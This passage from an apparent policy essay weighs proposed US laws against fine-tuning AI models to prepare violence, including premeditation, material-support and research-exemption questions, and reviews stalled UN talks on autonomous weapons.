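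The premeditation rule would probably change little. Premeditation means thinking about a killing beforehand, and it often separates first-degree murder from lesser crimes. Someone who built a device for a killing has usually left plenty of other evidence of planning. Premeditation is also not a crime by itself, so the rule would not help police arrest someone who had altered a model but attacked nobody. That requires a charge such as attempt, conspiracy or preparation. A British court needed no special AI law to convict Mohamad Al Bared of preparing terrorist acts after he built his drone for the Islamic State.

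US law already forbids giving services or expert help to a designated terrorist organisation, and hate-crime law covers many attacks on people chosen for their race or religion. Fishman knows that courts might reach the right result without his rules, but he thinks case law isn't enough and wants Congress to clarify the law. Doing so would bring a real but modest benefit.

The first two rules focus too narrowly on fine-tuning. An attacker's guilt should not depend on whether the model needed further training, so Congress would do better to cover any deliberate use of AI to prepare violence.

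Requiring proof of purpose keeps the proposal from harming research. A law that punished the training itself could put at risk both safety researchers, who train models on violent material to see what the models will do, and rescue services, which need software that finds people. Even with the requirement, an innocent researcher might face an investigation before prosecutors understood the work. Fishman also says that the law should not increase the liability of foundation model developers. This protects open publication but gives developers no new reason to be careful.

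Longer sentences would do little to deter a lone attacker who expects to die. But a programmer who alters models for a violent group may have a career and a family to lose, so the material-support rule could discourage skilled helpers, whom such groups find hard to replace.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and in 2019 they agreed on high-level principles. The November 2026 review conference failed to approve treaty negotiations, as JURIST reported, so government experts will keep drafting a text through 2028.

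A treaty would bind only the governments that joined it, but it could still affect non-state actors. Members might have to make banned conduct a crime at home, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. They might also have to secure their stocks and stop supplying such weapons to armed groups. By Russell's argument, a ban on mass production would also leave fewer finished weapons for anyone to buy, steal or receive from a sponsor.

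These effects would be strongest for armed groups and people directed by states, who can get military equipment from governments. They would be weak for a lone attacker with a consumer drone and a small vision model, since a weapons treaty is unlikely to ban either. A treaty that did ban them would impose heavy costs on research and farming, and few governments would sign it.

Even if the experts finish in 2028, states will need time to ratify any treaty and change their own laws. The United States and Russia opposed negotiations and may not join.
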